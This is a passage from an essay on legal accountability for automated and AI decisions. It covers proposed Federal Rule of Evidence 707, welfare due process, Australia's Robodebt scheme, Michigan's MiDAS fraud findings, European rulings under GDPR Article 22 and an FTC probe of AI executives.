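Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defenders' office in Idaho, told the committee the problem was already occurring. She said prosecutors increasingly introduce the output of analytical software through police officers and case agents who cannot explain how it works. She argued that few reported decisions mention this because trial judges often rule without writing an opinion. At the committee's May meeting, Roth called the current position untenable because a judge may admit a program's analysis through an ordinary witness without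 applying Rule 702 at all.

Other critics feared that the rule would make matters worse because lawyers could read it as a list of conditions for doing without a human expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group allied with corporate defendants, said that AI was too poorly understood for courts to consider machine opinions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted an expert to lay the groundwork every time, partly because documents about a program would probably come from its maker.

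Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, replied that the rule was meant to send parties back to Rule 702. He compared it to a road sign that says "Go Back" and hoped nobody would ever need to use it.

The rule would be stricter than current practice where judges admit AI output unchecked, and might be looser where they insist on an expert. Nobody has measured how common either practice is. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, asked federal trial judges how often they had encountered alleged deepfakes, and 931 replied. A similar survey about AI output offered without an expert would do more to settle the disagreement over the rule than another round of comments.

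Capra prepared three new drafts for the meeting on 7 May. The first required an expert to establish the output's reliability before the judge. The second allowed rare exceptions where there was other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The third also required an expert to be available for cross-examination at trial, which Capra acknowledged would turn Rule 707 into Rule 702. He also thought it would be hard to specify what such a witness must know, since an expert might simply testify that she pushed the button and the report came out.

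The members preferred the second draft, which does not make a live witness a condition of using AI evidence. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exception for simple instruments and requires advance notice. Its definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That would include systems that match faces or flag fraud, but might not include a program like Horizon, which added up transactions.

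The accompanying note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable. The party offering the result could overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show that it has a low error rate. Furman acknowledges that being unable to cross-examine a machine remains a concern. The note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a machine is right.

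The rule would do less for the accused than Roth or Welton wants. It would make the prosecution prove that the system is reliable, but it would not entitle the defence to run the program or see its code. The note tells judges to consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have had access. A judge who took that seriously could exclude output from a company that lets nobody else test its software, but another judge could accept the company's own studies.

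The committee decided not to send the draft forward in May. It planned to discuss the draft at a mini-conference during its fall 2026 meeting, where AI specialists and practising lawyers could say whether the rule was needed and how parties might prove reliability. The Justice Department said it would prefer no Rule 707. If the committee goes ahead, the revised rule will need another period of public comment.

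## Automated decisions outside the criminal trial

Rule 707 would not help a woman whose unemployment benefit stops because a computer found a mismatch in her records, since American agencies do not have to follow the Federal Rules of Evidence at their own hearings. Administrative law protects her instead, and in most democracies it entitles her to notice, reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to someone independent. It seldom entitles her to question the people who built or ran the software.

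### A hearing before the money stops

American welfare recipients have had a right to confront witnesses since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). When New York City planned to stop someone's payments, it let them write to a senior official, but they could not appear in person or question anyone until the payments had ended. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that due process requires a hearing before payments stop, because a mistake could leave an eligible person with nothing to live on while she appeals. The recipient must be told the reasons, and she may speak in person, bring a lawyer and cross-examine adverse witnesses. The official who decides must be impartial and must state the reasons and the evidence for the decision.

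The justices had human adverse witnesses in mind, such as a caseworker or a neighbour with a grudge. If the only evidence is a data match, a claimant faces the same difficulty as a defendant accused on the basis of a chromatograph. But due process, unlike the Confrontation Clause, does not depend on the word "witnesses", so a judge can ask which procedure would expose a mistake.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made that the main question. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing. The Court told judges to weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Eldridge lost the case, partly because disability decisions usually rest on standard medical reports, which officials can assess on paper. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticized the test that year for neglecting dignity. Under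 the test, Coleman could not justify a witness merely by saying that the claimant deserves to face one.

In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Court had already let the Social Security Administration rely on written reports from doctors who did not attend the hearing. The claimant could have summoned them but had not. As with the notice-and-demand laws for forensic analysts, the claimant must request a witness and know whom to request.

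Calling a witness would not have helped Houston's teachers challenge their EVAAS scores, because nobody outside the company that ran EVAAS could check them. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, noting that a score could be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code. He thought the proper remedy was to let the company keep its trade secrets but stop the district from using the scores to dismiss teachers. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. This was in effect an exclusion rule, though the judge based it on the teachers' inability to test their scores and did not consider whether someone could defend the scores in person.

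### How Robodebt made a debt

The benefits office in the first section, which spread a woman's earnings over months when she had none, has a real counterpart in the Australian scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the same arithmetic to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people.

Australia pays benefit by the fortnight, according to what the person earned in that fortnight. Suppose a man earns A$13,000 between July and December, loses his job, and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully declaring that he is earning nothing. The tax office's record shows only the A$13,000 and a period of employment, which the employer may have entered as the whole financial year. Dividing the A$13,000 by 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight.

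| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned each fortnight | A$1,000 | Nothing |
| What averaging shows | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit he received | None | Full rate |
| Result | Nothing to recover | An apparent overpayment every fortnight |

Suppose for simplicity that he can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing benefit, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$500 a fortnight would cut his payment by A$200. Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is A$2,600, and the 10 per cent penalty that the scheme often added raises the debt to A$2,860, although he owes nothing.

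For years before Robodebt, Australian officials had compared tax and benefit records and used a mismatch as a reason to look at a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking employers for exact payment dates. A Royal Commission investigated Robodebt and reported in July 2023. According to the report's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department treated the employer's figure as correct under Robodebt unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes for periods five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months.

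The planned savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The letters' designers deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number so that recipients would have to reply online. Some letters went to addresses that recipients had left years before. Other recipients logged in and confirmed the annual figure because it was right, without any warning that the department would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging, and the notices did not explain the calculation.

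In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a debt.

### Nobody had to defend the method

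Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

Recipients could appeal to the first tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. Tribunal members held that an average is not evidence of what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts of people who appealed, but went on averaging for everyone else. It could have challenged the decisions before the tribunal's second tier, whose rulings are public, but it never did. The first tier's decisions remained unpublished. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that these included rulings in 2017 by Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, and that the Royal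 Commission thought the lack of public rulings had shielded the government from bad publicity.

The department used similar tactics in the courts. When Madeleine Masterton, a recipient, went to the Federal Court in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove her debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence of steady earnings. The government then conceded a second case, *Amato*, and in November 2019 the court declared, by consent, that averaged tax data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

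Requiring an official to testify would probably not have stopped Robodebt early. At first-tier hearings the department usually sent documents and no representative, so a recipient had nobody to question. If an official had been required to attend, the man in the example could have asked how she knew he had earned A$500 in the first fortnight of March, and she would have had to admit that she had divided A$13,000 by 26. But tribunal members could see this from the papers, and they set debts aside without hearing from an official. Recipients who appealed needed their successful appeals to apply to other people more than they needed a witness.

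A witness requirement might still have helped because it would have been expensive to meet. From September 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and it could not have sent an official to defend more than a small fraction of them. But a requirement that applies only on appeal costs an agency little when few people appeal, and most recipients could not have told from the notice what there was to appeal against.

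For automated decisions, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit automated systems. It also recommended publishing first-tier decisions that settle important points of law, but it did not recommend a right to question officials. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects on people. People can learn from this that a program is involved, but not how it reached a particular result.

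Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the more powerful structural causes of disasters like Robodebt.

### Michigan's fraud findings

A Robodebt debt implied that a person had misreported their income, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency explicitly accused people of fraud. The agency's software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), began operating in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with those of employers, and sometimes spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

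If the figures differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire asking, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. She had ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and the system recorded a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 owed $5,000. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

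The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. A first check of 22,427 cases decided by the software alone showed that 93 per cent of the findings were wrong. After the fuller review, those cases could be compared with others in which staff had played some part.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
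| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Cases with human involvement had roughly half the error rate of those without it, but nearly 10,000 people in them were still wrongly accused. The staff may have prevented many errors, or they may have handled cases in which fraud was already more likely. Automation bias could explain some of the mistakes they missed, but so could poor information, since staff who saw only the mismatch had little to check it against.

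Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to find fraud, and no official had to testify before the state took people's money. The remedy came through lawsuits against the state and, to a lesser extent, its officials. In 2017 the agency settled a federal case and accepted limits on finding fraud by software alone. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to give individual officials immunity from a due process claim, which allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide it. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages when it took their property without due process. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million, having already been refunding money it had wrongly collected.

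That is accountability in Bovens's sense, but the claimants waited years for it, and some went bankrupt in the meantime. A hearing before the first garnishment would have helped them more than a share of the $20 million, provided the agency had to produce evidence of intent to deceive. A mismatch between two databases is not evidence of intent, whoever presents it.

### Human intervention and explanation in Europe

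European law gives people rights against automated decisions whether or not they have a case in court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

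The word "solely" lets organisations try to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected one such attempt in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had made the decisions. The judges were not persuaded that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the employees were qualified to assess and had not asked the drivers for their side. The court did not need to question the employees to reach that view, because Uber had the burden of proving that they had exercised judgment and not merely signed off.

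In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a decision split between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores predicting how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, and SCHUFA would not tell the applicant how it had weighed the data, claiming a trade secret. SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision, but the bank did not know how the score worked. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the applicant could not demand an explanation from anyone. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, and the court dealt with it by making the organisation that has the knowledge answerable, without needing to identify an individual within SCHUFA.

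In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, found her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to know, in intelligible terms, the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The claimant in the previous section whose score fell from 84 to 58 without the change of bank account would have this kind of explanation without hiring an expert. If Dun & Bradstreet pleads a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must see the information and decide how much of it she gets.

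Such an explanation can still be false or incomplete, and the person receiving it may be unable to tell. In the Austrian case, the data the company had disclosed pointed to good creditworthiness, which gave reason for suspicion. The human intervention that Article 22 provides could help if the person intervening can rerun the score and overrule it. The regulation does not say that this person must have designed or operated the system, or that the customer may question them under oath.

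Lawmakers have since moved towards permitting more automation with safeguards. In Britain, rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026 let organisations make most significant decisions automatically, unless they use especially sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must inform the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention when she asks. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Under either approach, most people would deal with a human only after they complained.

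### When the institution pays

A tribunal can annul a debt, the agency can refund the money, and a court can order the state to pay compensation, all without an individual testifying. The person with the false debt may care more about these remedies than about who made the mistake. Robodebt also involved no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, since anyone could reproduce the calculation by hand.

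Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, thinks that something is still missing. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), he argues that due process and appeals depend on explanations that people give to other people, and that a responsible person must put the reasons into words if the law is to remain accountable. He adds a rule about identification in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), which is that AI systems must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

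1. An exercise of power over someone is legitimate only if she can get reasons for it.
2. A reason differs from a cause, because whoever gives it claims that it justifies the decision and can be asked to defend it.
3. Software can output text that looks like reasons, but cannot stand behind them.
4. A decision is accountable, therefore, only if particular people adopt the judgment and explain it.

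An institution might meet the first two steps with a reasoned letter, as tribunals do every day. Pasquale can reply that someone has to write the letter, and that an institution whose staff all say "the system did it" has no reasons to give. I think this is right about Robodebt, but it only supports requiring a named person to give reasons. The argument needs a further premise to justify cross-examination. A claimant may do better with a careful written explanation she can show an adviser than with a nervous official at a hearing.

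The Robodebt litigation supports Pasquale's position better than his general argument does. The class action began in 2019, and the government settled it for about A$112 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021, before anyone had to explain in public what officials knew, thought a massive blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, and the government produced more than 958,000 documents. Based on this evidence, the claimants alleged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia replaced the old settlement with one that requires the government to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation.

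Justice Beach attributed the new claim mainly to the documents, so the episode does not show that live questioning was decisive. But the claim, misfeasance in public office, requires proof that a public officer knew the conduct was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to that, and knew it would probably cause harm or ignored the risk. The claimants named five senior officials. Beach thought it would have been "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for its officials' actions, and that the hard part would have been proving their state of mind. Even the government's liability therefore depended on identifying particular people and establishing what they knew.

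Compensation aside, the individuals involved have faced few consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled colleagues in another department into believing that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, during his 2017 inquiry. Ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. The Commission cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister responsible in 2015 and later prime minister.

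Neither official will face prosecution on the Commission's referral. Both made important admissions when the Commission questioned them, but the law does not allow prosecutors to use those answers at a criminal trial. The Commission concluded that without them, a jury would have reasonable doubt about what each official had known. In this case, it was hard to make officials explain themselves at an inquiry and also keep the evidence needed to punish them. A legal system may have to use separate processes to get explanations and impose consequences.

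The questioning also took place in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that New South Wales's anti-corruption body has questioned politicians in public without preventing their later convictions. People who had received the letters may find a published report a poor substitute for hearing the officials themselves. The welfare organisation ACOSS (2026) predicted that the findings would be devastating for victims.

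Regulators sometimes seek testimony from named people well before any court case. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had sent demands for testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October 2026. Some people at other AI companies also received demands, though the agency did not identify them. The agency had already sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, its questions concern what the companies did and what they told their customers.

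The agency proceeded in an order similar to the one that worked against the Post Office, where lawyers had the fault records in hand when they questioned Fujitsu's witnesses. An executive can explain why the company released a model or gave it access to live websites, which no test of the model would reveal. She probably cannot explain why it produced a particular false statement about someone, and the agency may not need her to. In other cases the FTC has gone beyond questioning. Its 2023 order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly, issued after a data breach, bound the chief executive personally, requiring him to run a security programme at certain companies he leads in future.

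Seeking out individuals gives a regulator discretion that it can misuse. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected to keep receiving disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demands, which arrived on the day the company was presenting its share offering, appeared to bear this out. A rule requiring every company whose software produces accusations to name the person who must answer for it would leave less room for choosing targets. The FTC's hearings are also normally private and serve the agency's case. A person falsely accused by a model would have no right to attend or ask questions.
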